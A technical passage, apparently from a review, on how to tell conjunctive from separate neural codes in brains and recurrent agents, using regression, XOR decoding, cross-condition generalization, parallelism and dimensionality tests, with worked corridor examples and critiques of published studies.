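The corridor task needs no such reversal. The agent must turn right if it is at the junction and the cue was "right", and a linear policy head can compute this from the 12-unit code. In the simpler Rune T-Maze in *ALER*, an Invert rune reverses the cue's effect. A linear decoder recovers the required turn perfectly there, which is evidence of an interaction between cue and rule.

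An interaction also helps when a network has to represent two things at once. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, studied monkeys that chose between two gambles, one on the left of a screen and one on the right. If the responses to the two offers add up and the code is separate, a high-value offer on the left and a low-value one on the right produce

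$$a(\text{left}) + b(\text{high}) + a(\text{right}) + b(\text{low})$$

plus a constant. Exchanging the offers gives the same sum. The activity contains both values and both places, but not which value belongs to which place. This is known as the binding problem, and an interaction solves it because c(left, high) + c(right, low) differs from c(left, low) + c(right, high).

Johnston and colleagues analysed 929 neurons from five brain regions. A model with an interaction between value and side fitted best for 10% to 19% of neurons, depending on the region. They also compared the direction in which the population's activity changed with value on each side. If the part of this change that both sides share has length B, and the interaction has length C and lies at right angles to it, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is

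$$\frac{B^2 - C^2}{B^2 + C^2}$$

which is 1 for a separate code and 0 when the two lengths are equal. In all five regions the directions were less similar than noise alone would explain, and in four of them they were still partly aligned. Johnston and colleagues interpret this as a compromise. The interaction keeps the two offers apart, while the shared part lets one decoder estimate value on either side.

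In the review *Cognitive Control*, Badre (2024) describes a similar trade-off for whole tasks. Components that several tasks share can be reused quickly in a new task but interfere with one another. Conjunctive representations interfere less but are harder to learn and to apply to new tasks. Human EEG recordings have revealed both kinds of representation at the same time, so finding one does not rule out the other.

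### Mixed units and conjunctive populations

Neuroscientists often ask about single units instead of populations. A unit has pure selectivity if it responds to only one of two variables. If it responds to both, it has linear mixed selectivity when their effects add and nonlinear mixed selectivity when their effects interact. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* gives the example of a "grandmother" cell, which responds to one combination of features but to none of the features alone.

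A unit that responds to both variables is not necessarily evidence of a conjunctive code. Suppose unit 1 encodes position p and unit 2 encodes the cue q, and we rotate the activity by 45 degrees. The new units are

$$h_1 = \frac{p+q}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{p-q}{\sqrt 2}$$

After the rotation, both units respond to both variables, but the cue still has the same effect at every position. The same holds for any number of units, because a rotation multiplies the interaction by a matrix, which leaves an interaction of zero at zero. Rotation also preserves lengths, so the shares of variance don't change.

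Ostojic and Fusi distinguish geometry, the arrangement of activity patterns, from modularity, the grouping of units by what they respond to. A rotation preserves geometry but can destroy modularity. Whether a code is separate or conjunctive depends on its geometry. Similarly, *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) points out that mixed tuning in single neurons is compatible with both low- and high-dimensional codes, and that only nonlinear mixing can raise the dimension.

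A population has an interaction if and only if at least one of its units does, but the number of such units is a poor measure of the interaction's size. If one unit in a network of 64 has an interaction, a rotation can spread it over all 64 without making it larger. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports a recurrent network in which 99.9% of 1,000 units had a statistically significant interaction between the choice and the phase of the task. This shows that nearly every unit had some interaction, but not that the interaction accounted for much of the activity.

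### Mixing without an incentive

Networks can develop mixed units even when the task gives them no reason to combine variables. Fanthomme and Monasson (2020), in *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to keep running totals of several independent signals, with older inputs counting for less. Each total had its own output, and no output depended on two totals together. In networks with linear units, the hidden state after training is

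$$h_t = \sum_k \alpha_k\, y_{k,t}\, l_k$$

where y_{k,t} is the running total of signal k, l_k is a fixed vector and α_k a constant. Each unit's activity is a weighted sum of all the totals, so the units are mixed but the code is separate.

Fanthomme and Monasson also trained networks of 1,000 units whose activity cannot fall below zero. With two signals, the activity of unit i was

$$h_i = \max(0,\ s_{i1}\,y_1 + s_{i2}\,y_2)$$

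The input to each unit is still additive, but setting negative values to zero creates an interaction between the totals. If a unit has both weights equal to 1 and each total is +1 or −1, its activity is 2 when both totals are positive and 0 in the other three cases. Its variance is split equally among the first total, the second total and their interaction. A code can therefore be separate before the nonlinearity and partly conjunctive after it. The totals remain easy to decode, because subtracting the activity of a unit with the opposite weights gives y₁ + y₂ exactly.

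In most recurrent agents, experimenters record the hidden state after such a nonlinearity, so they should expect some interaction in any agent, whatever its task. An untrained network is a useful comparison here too.

The mixing depended on how the signals entered and left the network. In the main experiments, every unit received every signal and contributed to every output. Fanthomme and Monasson then gave each signal its own group of units, for both input and output. The networks split into independent groups with pure selectivity and performed about as well. When they lifted the restriction on either the inputs or the outputs, mixed units reappeared. They conclude that mixed solutions arise because they far outnumber pure ones when the input and output weights have no particular structure.

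*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) shows that pressure to save energy can also be enough to favour linear mixing, depending on the range of values the variables take together. Mixed units therefore don't prove that a task requires its variables to be combined.

### Where the terms come from

The word "conjunctive" became common through research on the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation. Grid cells there fire at regularly spaced places, and head-direction cells fire when the animal faces a certain way. Since 2006, neuroscientists have called neurons that combine the two properties conjunctive cells. *Learning place cells, grid cells and invariances with excitatory and inhibitory plasticity* describes them as firing like grid cells in space, but only in a particular head direction. Place and head direction interact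 strongly in such a cell, because its place preference disappears when the animal turns around.

Some researchers use "conjunctive" more loosely. *Microcircuits for spatial coding in the medial entorhinal cortex* cites a suggestion that most cells in the region are conjunctive because place, speed and direction all have some influence on them, but argues that most of these cells strongly prefer one variable. Under either usage, the effects could add or interact.

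Splitter cells are the closest parallel to the corridor task. These neurons, studied mostly in the hippocampus of rats and mice, fire differently on a stretch shared by two routes depending on where the animal came from or is going. Two independent studies first described them in rats that alternated between the arms of a maze with a common central stem. They typically make up 10% to 60% of the place cells active on the shared stretch, according to a review by Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer (2023), *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal*. Some splitter cells fire in the same place on both routes but at different rates, some fire on only one route, and others fire in a different place on each route.

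The model in *Modeling flexible behavior with remapping-based hippocampal sequence learning* (Ito and Toyoizumi, 2024) produces splitter cells in much the same way as the 20-unit code. When the simulated animal reaches a familiar place by a new route, the mismatch with its expectations creates a second internal state for that place. After learning, some of the model's neurons fire there only before a left turn and others only before a right turn.

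The term "nonlinear mixed selectivity" is mainly associated with Rigotti, Barak and colleagues' 2013 study of prefrontal cortex neurons, *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. Its central argument is that nonlinear mixing raises the dimension of the activity, which lets a linear readout produce many more kinds of response. It is less clear how common neurons with this selectivity are, since *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both regions it compared.

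### Correlated variables

Several other kinds of code can resemble a conjunctive one. For example, if two variables are correlated, a unit that encodes one will appear to respond to the other as well. *INTENSE* (Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues, 2026) tested neurons in the hippocampus of freely moving mice against 17 variables, such as position, speed and contact with objects. Of the neurons that responded to at least one variable, 19.0% appeared to respond to two or more. After accounting for correlations between the variables, *INTENSE* reclassified a large fraction of these neurons.

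Correlation can also imitate an interaction. Suppose the corridor is wide and the agent gradually drifts towards the side on which it will turn. With the cue q = ±1, its distance from the centre line at position p might be

$$0.1\,p\,q$$

with negative values for the left side. A unit that encodes only this sideways position responds more strongly to the cue near the junction than at the start. An experimenter who recorded only p and q would attribute 79% of the unit's variance to the cue and 21% to an interaction between cue and position.

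Real animals do something similar. In one of the two original studies of splitter cells, 94% of the place cells active on the central stem fired differently before left and right turns. Duvelle and colleagues report that this fell to 67% when the analysis controlled for running speed, head direction and sideways position, so over a quarter of the apparent splitter cells no longer qualified.

Experimenters can run such controls only for variables they have measured. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* describes a network that tracks three objects with related positions. Units that encode only the third object would appear mixed to an experimenter who knew about only the other two.

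When two variables always change together, as position and elapsed time do in an agent that never stops, the decomposition cannot distinguish a conjunctive code from an additive one. Only 10 of the 100 combinations of position and time ever occur, and either kind of code can reproduce any activity at those ten.

### A third variable computed from both

Sometimes an interaction is real, but the network encodes a single quantity that depends on both variables. Suppose the reward is at position 1 after a left cue and at position 10 after a right cue, and one unit encodes the agent's distance to the reward, which is p − 1 after a left cue and 10 − p after a right one. The distance averages 4.5 across the two cues at every position, and 4.5 across positions after either cue. The position part and the cue part are therefore both zero, and the interaction accounts for all of the unit's variance.

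This code is entirely conjunctive by the formal definition, but it does not give each combination of position and cue its own pattern. The unit has the same activity at position 3 after a left cue as at position 8 after a right cue, because both are two steps from the reward. It is better described as encoding distance to the goal than as encoding position and cue jointly. The same caution applies to the required turn in *ALER*, because a unit that encodes only the turn has a pure interaction between cue and rule.

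Splitter cells raise this problem. In their review, Duvelle and colleagues consider a plus-shaped maze where a rat starts in the south arm and goes to either the east or the west arm. A cell whose firing in the south arm differs between the two trips might encode the whole route, the goal, the coming turn or the current rule about where food is. Goals alone can't explain every case, since some cells distinguish between two routes to the same goal. Duvelle and colleagues conclude that the contributions of the other factors remain unclear, partly because changing one usually changes the rest.

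### Changes of gain

A variable can also change the strength of a unit's response without changing what it responds to. If f(x) is the response to position and the cue multiplies it by a gain g(y), the activity is g(y)f(x). With bars for averages, the interaction is

$$\big(g(y)-\bar g\big)\big(f(x)-\bar f\big)$$

The interaction is zero only if the gain or the response to position is constant. But a gain change is much simpler than a different pattern for every combination, because it scales the curve of activity against position without changing its shape.

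Hardcastle, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *A Multiplexed, Heterogeneous, and Adaptive Code for Navigation in Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, found changes of this kind when they compared 234 neurons during slow and fast running in mice searching for food. At slow speeds 62 neurons encoded both position and head direction, and at fast speeds 99 did. The tuning curves had similar shapes at both speeds, so much of the increase probably came from tuning that was already present at slow speeds but too weak to detect. A count of mixed neurons can therefore rise when only the gain has changed.

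The same study shows how the choice of scale affects the result. Hardcastle and colleagues classified neurons with a model that adds the effects of position, direction and speed and then takes the exponential, so the effects multiply in the firing rate. This method classified 37% of 794 neurons as mixed, while an older method that looks for tuning curves of standard shapes classified 7% as mixed. In the model, a neuron that responds to both position and direction has an interaction in its firing rate but none in the logarithm of that rate.

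The table compares four codes for position and cue in the corridor. In the third, the position units are 50% more active after a right cue. The fourth is the distance code, with the reward at one end of the corridor or the other.

| Code | Dimensions | Variance from position | Variance from cue | Variance from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per position and one per cue | 10 | 64% | 36% | 0% |
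| One unit per combination | 19 | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| One unit per position, with a gain set by the cue | 10 | 96% | 0.4% | 4% |
| One unit for distance to the reward | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A code for these twenty combinations cannot be separate if it has more than 10 dimensions, but a code with 10 or fewer is not necessarily separate. The gain code has an interaction but the same number of dimensions as the separate code, and the code that is all interaction has only one dimension. In the gain code, the cue's additive part is only 0.4% of the variance, yet the cue can be decoded perfectly because the summed activity of the ten units is 1 after a left cue and 1.5 after a right one.

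## Tests that tell joint from separate coding

In recordings from a real agent, noise and uneven sampling obscure the interaction part of the code. Experimenters can estimate that part by regression or look for its effects on linear decoders. The examples below use the separate 12-unit code for the corridor, with one unit for each position and one for each cue, and the conjunctive 20-unit code, with one unit for each combination of position and cue.

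### Regression with interaction terms

The experimenter fits two models to each unit's activity in some episodes and compares their errors on the rest. The additive model has a baseline, nine position terms and one cue term, for a total of 11 free parameters. The interaction model adds nine interaction terms, so it can give each of the twenty combinations of position and cue its own value. For the 12-unit code, both models predict the new activity perfectly. For the 20-unit code, the interaction model is still perfect, but the additive model explains only 53% of the variance.

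The comparison needs held-out data because noise alone resembles a conjunctive code. If the hidden state contains only random noise, the average activity still differs slightly between combinations. On average, 47% of this variance is attributed to position, 5% to the cue and 47% to the interaction, the same shares as in the 20-unit code.

Held-out data remove this illusion, but they can also hide a small interaction. If the noise in a unit has variance σ² and the training data contain n visits to each combination, estimating the nine extra terms adds

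$$\frac{9\,\sigma^2}{20\,n}$$

to the average squared error on new data. The interaction model wins only if the true interaction has more variance than this. With σ² = 1 and five visits to each combination, the threshold is 0.09.

If the agent visits some combinations of position and cue more often than others, averaging over positions or cues mixes the effects of the two variables. Fitting all the terms together avoids this, as long as every combination occurs.

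Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, used regression to track how a neural code changed during learning. They recorded 376 neurons in two macaques that saw a colour and then a shape. A reward followed blue with a square or green with a diamond, but not the other two pairs. For each neuron, the regression gave one coefficient for colour, one for shape and one for their interaction. In the earliest sessions, the coefficients were scattered as expected from random mixing. By the last sessions, they had moved towards a pattern in which neurons respond mainly to the interaction, the only one of the three that predicts reward.

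### Decoding a combined target

In a second test, a linear decoder must predict a target that depends on both variables at once. The correct answer is "yes" for a left cue at a near position (1 to 5) or a right cue at a far position (6 to 10), and "no" otherwise. This is an exclusive-or (XOR) target.

In an additive code, switching the cue from left to right changes the decoder's output by the same amount at every position. If the switch raises the output, the decoder can be correct for both cues at the far positions, but at each near position it must be wrong for at least one. Its accuracy is therefore at most 10 + 5 = 15 of the 20 combinations, or 75%, while the 20-unit code allows 100%.

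Decoders trained on an additive code usually score closer to 50%. When all the combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of an additive code correlates with the target, so logistic regression has no signal to fit. A score between 50% and 75% is ambiguous, but a score clearly above 75% is evidence of an interaction. Noise that has the same distribution at every combination cannot raise an additive code's score above 75%.

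The limit depends on balanced data. Suppose that 45% of the recorded states come from near positions after a left cue, 5% from far positions after a right cue, and 25% from each of the other two groups. A decoder that answers "yes" only for a left cue at a near position is wrong only for the 5% from far positions after a right cue. An additive code is enough for this decoder to reach 95% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy is also 95%, because it gets every "no" case and 90% of the "yes" cases right. The experimenter therefore has to give equal weight to all four groups, not just to the two answers.

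A high score does not show what kind of interaction the network has. A single unit that encodes a third variable, such as the planned turn in a maze with changing rules, can be enough to produce one. A network that scores low may still have an interaction of another form, such as one that distinguishes odd positions from even ones.

### Training at some positions and testing at others

The third test trains a cue decoder at positions 1 to 5 and applies it unchanged at positions 6 to 10. In the 12-unit code, the decoder relies on the two cue units, which behave the same way at every position, so it makes no errors. In the 20-unit code, the units that are active at positions 6 to 10 were silent throughout training and have weights of zero, so the decoder performs at chance.

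Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call this score cross-condition generalization performance. The experimenter trains the decoder on some combinations of variable values, tests it on others, and averages the results over different choices of training and test combinations. An ordinary held-out test divides only the episodes, so every combination appears in both the training and test data.

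Bernardi and colleagues applied it to 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two frontal areas of monkeys. Each of four images required a particular response, and all the correct responses reversed without warning every 50 to 70 trials, so the monkeys had to keep track of the current context. A linear decoder identified the context with similar accuracy in the two frontal areas, but their codes were very different. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, decoding accuracy was about 90% but generalization was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, during a period mostly before the image appeared, decoding accuracy was also about 90% and generalization was about 80%.

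Generalization for context was worse on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the frontal areas. Ordinary decoding also fell, by 0.05 to 0.07 in all three areas. Bernardi and colleagues contrast this decline, which was not significant, with the decline in generalization. But the decoding estimates were about three times as uncertain, so the data do not establish that mistakes are more closely related to generalization than to decoding.

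### Parallel coding directions

A related measure needs no decoder. At each position x, subtract the average hidden state after a left cue from the average after a right cue:

$$d(x) = r(x,\text{right}) - r(x,\text{left})$$

The parallelism score is the average cosine of the angle between these directions over all 45 pairs of positions. It is 1 for the 12-unit code and 0 for the 20-unit code.

The score is closely related to the decomposition into additive parts and an interaction. Let ρ be the cue part's share of the variance that the cue part and the interaction have together. If the cue changes activity by the same distance at all N positions, then

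$$\text{parallelism} = \frac{N\rho - 1}{N - 1}$$

In the 20-unit code, the cue part has a variance of 0.05 and the interaction 0.45, so ρ is 0.1 and the score is zero. The gain code, in which the position units are 50% more active after a right cue, has the same ρ and score. A cue decoder trained on the gain code's first five positions fails at the others, although the interaction is only 4% of the total variance. That share is small because most of the variance comes from position, but the interaction makes up nearly all of the difference between the cues.

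For a variable with two values and eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues try all 24 ways to pair the conditions, rather than assume one, and report the highest score. Taking the highest raises the score even for random data, so they compare it with shuffled data treated in the same way. *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) extended the measure to variables with more than two values, such as position. One would compute the direction from, say, position 3 to position 8 after each cue, take the cosine between the two directions, and average the cosines over all pairs of positions.

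Ito and colleagues used brain scans of people who had to follow a logical, a sensory and a motor rule together. In the regions where parallelism was significant, it averaged 0.22 for logical rules, 0.15 for sensory ones and 0.29 for motor ones. These numbers look low, but noise reduces the cosine between two measured directions even if the true directions are identical. With U units, noise variance σ² in each, n visits to each combination and a true difference of length L, the measured cosine is roughly

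$$\frac{L^2}{L^2 + 2U\sigma^2/n}$$

For 64 units, σ² = 1, n = 16 and L² = 8, perfectly parallel directions give a score of only 0.5. Splitting the visits to each position in half and comparing the directions from the two halves shows how high the score could be.

### Codes that pass both tests

A code can score well on both the combined target and generalization. Let p be −1 at near positions and +1 at far ones, let q be −1 for a left cue and +1 for a right one, and let three units have the activity

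$$h = (p,\; q,\; k\,p\,q)$$

where k sets the size of the interaction. At near positions the cue changes activity along (0, 1, −k), and a decoder trained there uses those weights. At far positions its output is q(1 − k²), which has the correct sign whenever k is below 1. Meanwhile the third unit gives the combined target directly, for any k above zero.

The table shows what happens with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each unit and plenty of training data.

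| k | Variance from interaction | Parallelism | Cue decoder, trained near and tested far | Combined-target decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.60 | 91% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 0.28 | 76% | 93% |
| 1 | 33% | 0 | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 67% | −0.60 | 0.4% | 100% |

At k = 0.5, both decoders work well. The score on the combined target depends on the size of the interaction relative to the noise, while the generalization score depends on its size relative to the cue's additive part. Whether a code is joint or separate is therefore a matter of degree, and reporting only one score can make the same code look joint or separate.

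Bernardi and colleagues found this mixture in a network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. Linear decoders on the network's last hidden layer could learn all of them, with an average accuracy of 0.96, but only the two trained distinctions generalized.

The bottom row of the table shows a reversed axis. A decoder that is wrong almost every time has found a consistent signal, but the signal has the opposite meaning in the test conditions. This happens with the single unit for distance to the reward, because the cue determines which end of the corridor holds the reward. Small distances mean a left cue at positions 1 to 5 but a right cue at positions 6 to 10, so the decoder scores 0%. Wójcik and colleagues likewise found below-chance generalization for both colour and shape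 in a simulated population that encoded only their interaction.

Averaging a decoder's scores can hide a reversal. If the decoder scores 100% for one choice of test positions and 0% for another, the average is 50%, the same as for a code with no shared direction. Reporting the score for each choice is safer.

### When generalization scores mislead

An additive code can fail the generalization test. Suppose one unit contains q + p and another contains p. At near positions the first unit is −2 after a left cue and 0 after a right one, so the decoder sets its threshold at −1. At far positions it is 0 or 2, both above the threshold, so the decoder always outputs "right" and scores 50%, although the cue has the same effect at every position and parallelism is 1. Bernardi and colleagues warn about this arrangement, in which the four conditions form a parallelogram instead of a rectangle. Subtracting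 the average activity at each position before testing solves the problem. Noise that is larger in some directions can also tilt the decoder's weights so that a change of position affects its output.

The cue's signal may be weaker at the test positions. If one unit encodes the cue as ±1 near the start and ±0.2 at later positions, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, a decoder's accuracy falls from 98% to 66%. A decoder trained at the later positions would also score 66%, so the lower score doesn't mean the decoder has failed to generalize. The useful comparison is with a decoder trained and tested under the test conditions. In a second experiment by Wójcik and colleagues, two new colours had the same meanings as the two old ones. By the end of learning, a decoder trained on one pair of colours read the other pair about as well as an ordinary decoder did.

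Holding out a long stretch of the corridor is a stricter test than holding out one position at a time. Suppose two units encode the cue along a direction that turns by 16° with every step down the corridor. A decoder tested on a single held-out position is always right, because its training data include nearby positions with similar directions. A decoder trained at positions 1 to 5 scores only 60% at positions 6 to 10, even without noise.

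Experiments with eight conditions have a similar weakness. Bernardi and colleagues trained a decoder on three of the four conditions on each side of a distinction and tested it on the fourth. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses the same split with language models. If three two-valued variables define the conditions and one of them hardly affects the activity, every held-out condition produces nearly the same activity as a training condition. The score can then be high even if the other two variables interact strongly.

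The chance baseline also needs care. Shuffling the labels of individual trials removes the differences between conditions, so the shuffled scores cluster tightly around 50%. When the conditions are clearly separated but randomly arranged, the scores vary much more, because all the states from a held-out condition can land on the correct side of the decoder's boundary by luck. Bernardi and colleagues therefore use a second baseline, which moves the states from each condition to a random place while keeping their spread. This makes a lucky arrangement less likely to be mistaken for a shared code.

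### Counting dimensions

To count the dimensions of the corridor code, the experimenter averages the hidden states for each combination and finds the independent directions in which the twenty averages vary. More than ten dimensions rule out a separate code. But with enough units, noise makes the averages vary in all 19 possible directions, so a direction should count only if it also explains variance in averages from a second set of episodes.

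Another test, shattering dimensionality, measures how many distinctions a linear decoder can make. It is the decoder's average accuracy over every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. Twenty conditions can be divided in 92,378 ways, so an experimenter would test a random sample. If eight conditions form the corners of a cube, as in a separate code for three two-valued variables, a linear decoder can learn only 7 of the 35 divisions perfectly.

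In the recordings of Bernardi and colleagues, this average was 0.70 to 0.75 before the image appeared and about 0.88 afterwards. They compared it with 100 simulated separate codes that had the same generalization scores as the neurons, and in every brain area the neurons scored higher than all of the simulations. These populations therefore had an interaction, although context and the expected reward generalized well for part of the trial.

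*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* illustrates how extra dimensions can reduce generalization. If activity patterns form a flat ring, a decoder that separates top from bottom on the left half also works on the right half. Bending the ring out of its plane adds dimensions and makes the decoder less reliable.

However, low dimensionality is not evidence of a separate code. In the study by Wójcik and colleagues, the code lost dimensions as it became more purely conjunctive. During learning, shattering dimensionality fell, and the largest component's share of the variance rose from 47% to 58%. Decoding of colour and shape became worse, but decoding of their combination did not.

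### Comparing patterns of similarity

Kikumoto and Mayr developed a test for human EEG, which records from the scalp and cannot isolate single neurons. A later version of the experiment, in *The role of conjunctive representations in prioritizing and selecting planned actions* (Kikumoto, Mayr and colleagues, 2022), used three rules that each translated four stimulus positions into key presses, giving twelve combinations of rule and stimulus. At each moment of every trial, a linear classifier estimated the probability of each combination. The probabilities form a profile of similarity, because the classifier tends to confuse combinations that produce similar activity.

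The researchers then regressed each profile on several predicted profiles at once. One has high probabilities for all combinations with the same rule, another for those with the same stimulus, and a third for those with the same response. The conjunction profile has a high probability only for the exact combination. In the corridor, for a state from position 5 after a right cue, the position profile would have two high entries, the cue profile ten, and the conjunction profile one.

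The response depends on rule and stimulus together, so a network that encoded only the response would pass a simple test for an interaction between them. This method avoids this problem by including the response, so that the conjunction has to explain something the response does not. The corridor version could include the distance to the reward in the same way.

The 24 participants prepared two actions and learned only later which to carry out. During preparation, the conjunction was detectable for both the more likely action (t = 2.61) and the less likely one (t = 2.10), while the responses were not. The evidence for the conjunctions is modest compared with that for the rule (t = 6.59). A stronger conjunction for the more likely action was associated with faster and more accurate responses when participants had to carry out that action, and with slower responses and more errors when they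 had to carry out the other.

Kikumoto and colleagues convert each probability P to log odds, log(P/(1 − P)), before the regression. Applying the method to a recurrent agent requires the plain logarithm of P instead, because log odds can create a false conjunction coefficient when the classifier is very accurate. With the separate 12-unit code, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and an ideal classifier, log odds give a conjunction coefficient of about 1.8, compared with 4.0 for position and for the cue. With the plain logarithm, the conjunction coefficient is exactly zero. The error is much smaller when no class gets a probability near 1, as is usual with EEG. Doubling the noise reduces the false coefficient to 0.08, compared with 1.04 for each variable.

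In *Adaptive behavior is guided by integrated representations of controlled and non-controlled information*, Huang, Ritz and Jiang (2025) combined similarity regression with a test of overlap between the codes. They recorded EEG from 40 people who had learned two kinds of association with coloured words. For each kind, they found the directions in the activity that best distinguished its categories, then tried to decode the other kind from those directions alone. Accuracy was above chance but lower than when they used the other kind's own directions. This pattern matched their simulations of partly overlapping codes.

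Overlap and interaction are different properties, though. In the 20-unit corridor code, each direction that distinguishes positions combines a left-cue unit and a right-cue unit with equal weights. Activity along these directions carries no information about the cue, so a test of overlap would show position and cue as completely separate, even though the code is as conjunctive as possible.

### Two monkeys and eighty recurrent networks

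Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, used these tests to compare individuals. Two monkeys chose between a left and a right target. A grey vertical rectangle or a yellow square told them to repeat their previous choice, and a grey horizontal rectangle or a purple square told them to switch. The correct choice depended on the previous choice and the rule together, so it was a combined target for decoding.

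The monkeys were equally accurate, but their prefrontal neurons coded the task differently while the cue was visible. In the first monkey, the cue's shape generalized best. The rule was decodable, but its generalization was at chance until after the cue disappeared. In the second monkey, the rule generalized best and shape did not generalize. Reaction times followed the same pattern, with small differences between shapes in the first monkey and between rules in the second.

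A linear decoder could not recover shape from the second monkey's neural activity when all the conditions were combined, but it could when the researchers analysed each rule separately. This could mean that the effect of shape depended on the rule, as in a conjunctive code. However, the second analysis also reduced noise by compressing the activity to three dimensions, and this alone might have made shape decodable.

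To explore where such differences come from, Fascianelli and colleagues trained 80 recurrent networks on the task by reinforcement learning. The networks had the same design, with 100 recurrent units, but different initial weights and trial sequences. Training stopped when a network completed at least 99% of trials and chose correctly in at least 90% of those. For each network, they subtracted the score for the rule from the score for shape. This difference tended to be smaller in networks that needed more training, with a correlation of −0.52 for ordinary decoding and −0.48 for generalization.

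They propose that networks that learn quickly keep much of the arrangement of their inputs, where shape has its own units, while longer training builds a code around the rule. Training time accounts for about a quarter of the variance in these differences. The researchers did not set the training time. Each network trained until it met the criterion, so the slow networks may have differed from the fast ones from the start. Continuing to train the fast networks would show whether training time itself changes the code. The second monkey needed longer training than the first, which fits the explanation, but two animals are too few to test it.

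The differences between shape and rule scores also correlated with the networks' reaction times (0.35 for decoding and 0.39 for generalization). The networks received the previous choice as an input when the cue appeared, whereas the monkeys had to remember it. The results therefore concern how a network combines variables, not how it stores the previous choice.

### Left and right in the human hippocampus

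In March 2026, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues reported a reversed axis in the human brain (*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*). They recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who used a joystick to chase fleeing prey on a screen. Many trials had two prey, and the researchers called the one the patient eventually caught "chosen" and the other "unchosen".

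They split each recording into 40-second pieces and calculated every neuron's average firing rate for each part of the screen, once by the patient's position and once by each prey's. They then trained a linear decoder to tell left from right using the rates sorted by the patient's position, and tested it on the rates sorted by a prey's.

| Decoder trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
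| Patient's position | Chosen prey | 0.73 |
| Patient's position | Unchosen prey | 0.32 |
| Chosen prey | Unchosen prey | 0.26 |
| Gaze | Patient's position | 0.79 |
| Gaze | Chosen prey | 0.62 |
| Gaze | Unchosen prey | 0.44 |

All but the last differed significantly from chance. Chericoni and colleagues interpret the score of 0.32 as generalization with an inverted axis, in which the code for the unchosen prey resembles the code for the patient's own position with its direction reversed.

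Correlated movements offer a simpler explanation. A patient chasing a prey tends to be on the same side of the screen as the prey, since catching it requires touching it. The unchosen prey may often be on the opposite side. Rates recorded when the chosen prey was on the left would mostly come from moments when the patient was also on the left, so the decoder would score above 0.5 even if the neurons encoded only the patient's position. For an unchosen prey on the opposite side, it would score below 0.5. Each rate averages over many moments, so even a moderate correlation could have a large effect.

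When Chericoni and colleagues classified single neurons, they accounted for correlated positions by fitting models that included several positions at once. They describe no such correction for the generalization test, which used the raw rates. Their shuffled baseline doesn't address the problem, because shuffling left and right also removes the effect of the correlation.

Even a genuine reversal would not show that the code is conjunctive. This test compares the directions for two different variables, the patient's position and a prey's, whereas the corridor test compares the directions for one variable at different values of another. A reversal could arise from effects that add, for example if a neuron fires more when the patient is on the left and less when the unchosen prey is on the left. The single-neuron models cannot show whether the code is conjunctive either, because they add the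 positions' effects inside an exponential and contain no interaction terms. A clearer test would use equal numbers of moments from all four combinations of the patient's side and the prey's side, and train the decoder for one variable while holding the other fixed.

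## Adding movement to a memory task

Movement that correlates with a task variable can make a code look conjunctive when it is not. This problem affects the best-known claim of conjunctive coding in a memory agent that can move. Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained agents on memory tasks without movement, then let them move during the delay. Units began to respond to place in a way that depended on the remembered stimulus, which they called conjunctive coding of time, space and stimulus.

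### Two tasks without movement

The simpler agents had 128 LSTM units, followed by a linear layer that fed a policy head and a value head. Lin and colleagues trained 50 agents on each task. In the duration task, an agent received two stimuli, each lasting 10 to 40 steps, with a 20-step delay between them, and had to report which was longer. In the nonmatch task, it saw a left or a right stimulus, waited 40 steps, then had to choose the one it had not seen. Once the agents were right more than 90% of the time, the researchers froze the weights and recorded hidden states for 5,000 episodes.

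Only the duration task requires an agent to track time to choose correctly. In the nonmatch task, the choice depends on one remembered bit.

### Time cells in trained and untrained networks

Neuroscientists call a neuron a time cell if it fires at a particular moment in an interval, and a ramping cell if its activity rises or falls steadily. Lin and colleagues applied similar criteria to hidden units. A time cell's average activity had to vary over the interval more than in 99% of shuffled versions, and a ramping cell's average activity had to follow a straight line closely. In both cases, the pattern also had to repeat across trials.

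Time cells and ramping cells appeared in both tasks, with more ramping cells in the duration task. But in untrained networks, almost every unit counted as a time cell and none as a ramping cell. The agents receive the same observation at every step of a delay, so until the hidden state settles, each unit's activity changes in the same way on every trial with the same starting state. The shuffled versions shift each trial by a random number of steps, which flattens the average, so almost any repeatable change passes the test. Finding time cells with this test is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to measure time.

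A follow-up with another type of recurrent network makes the origin of these patterns explicit. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, used units whose activity is a complex number. During a delay, the network multiplies each number by a constant, and if that constant has magnitude 1, the real part follows

$$\cos(\omega t + \varphi)$$

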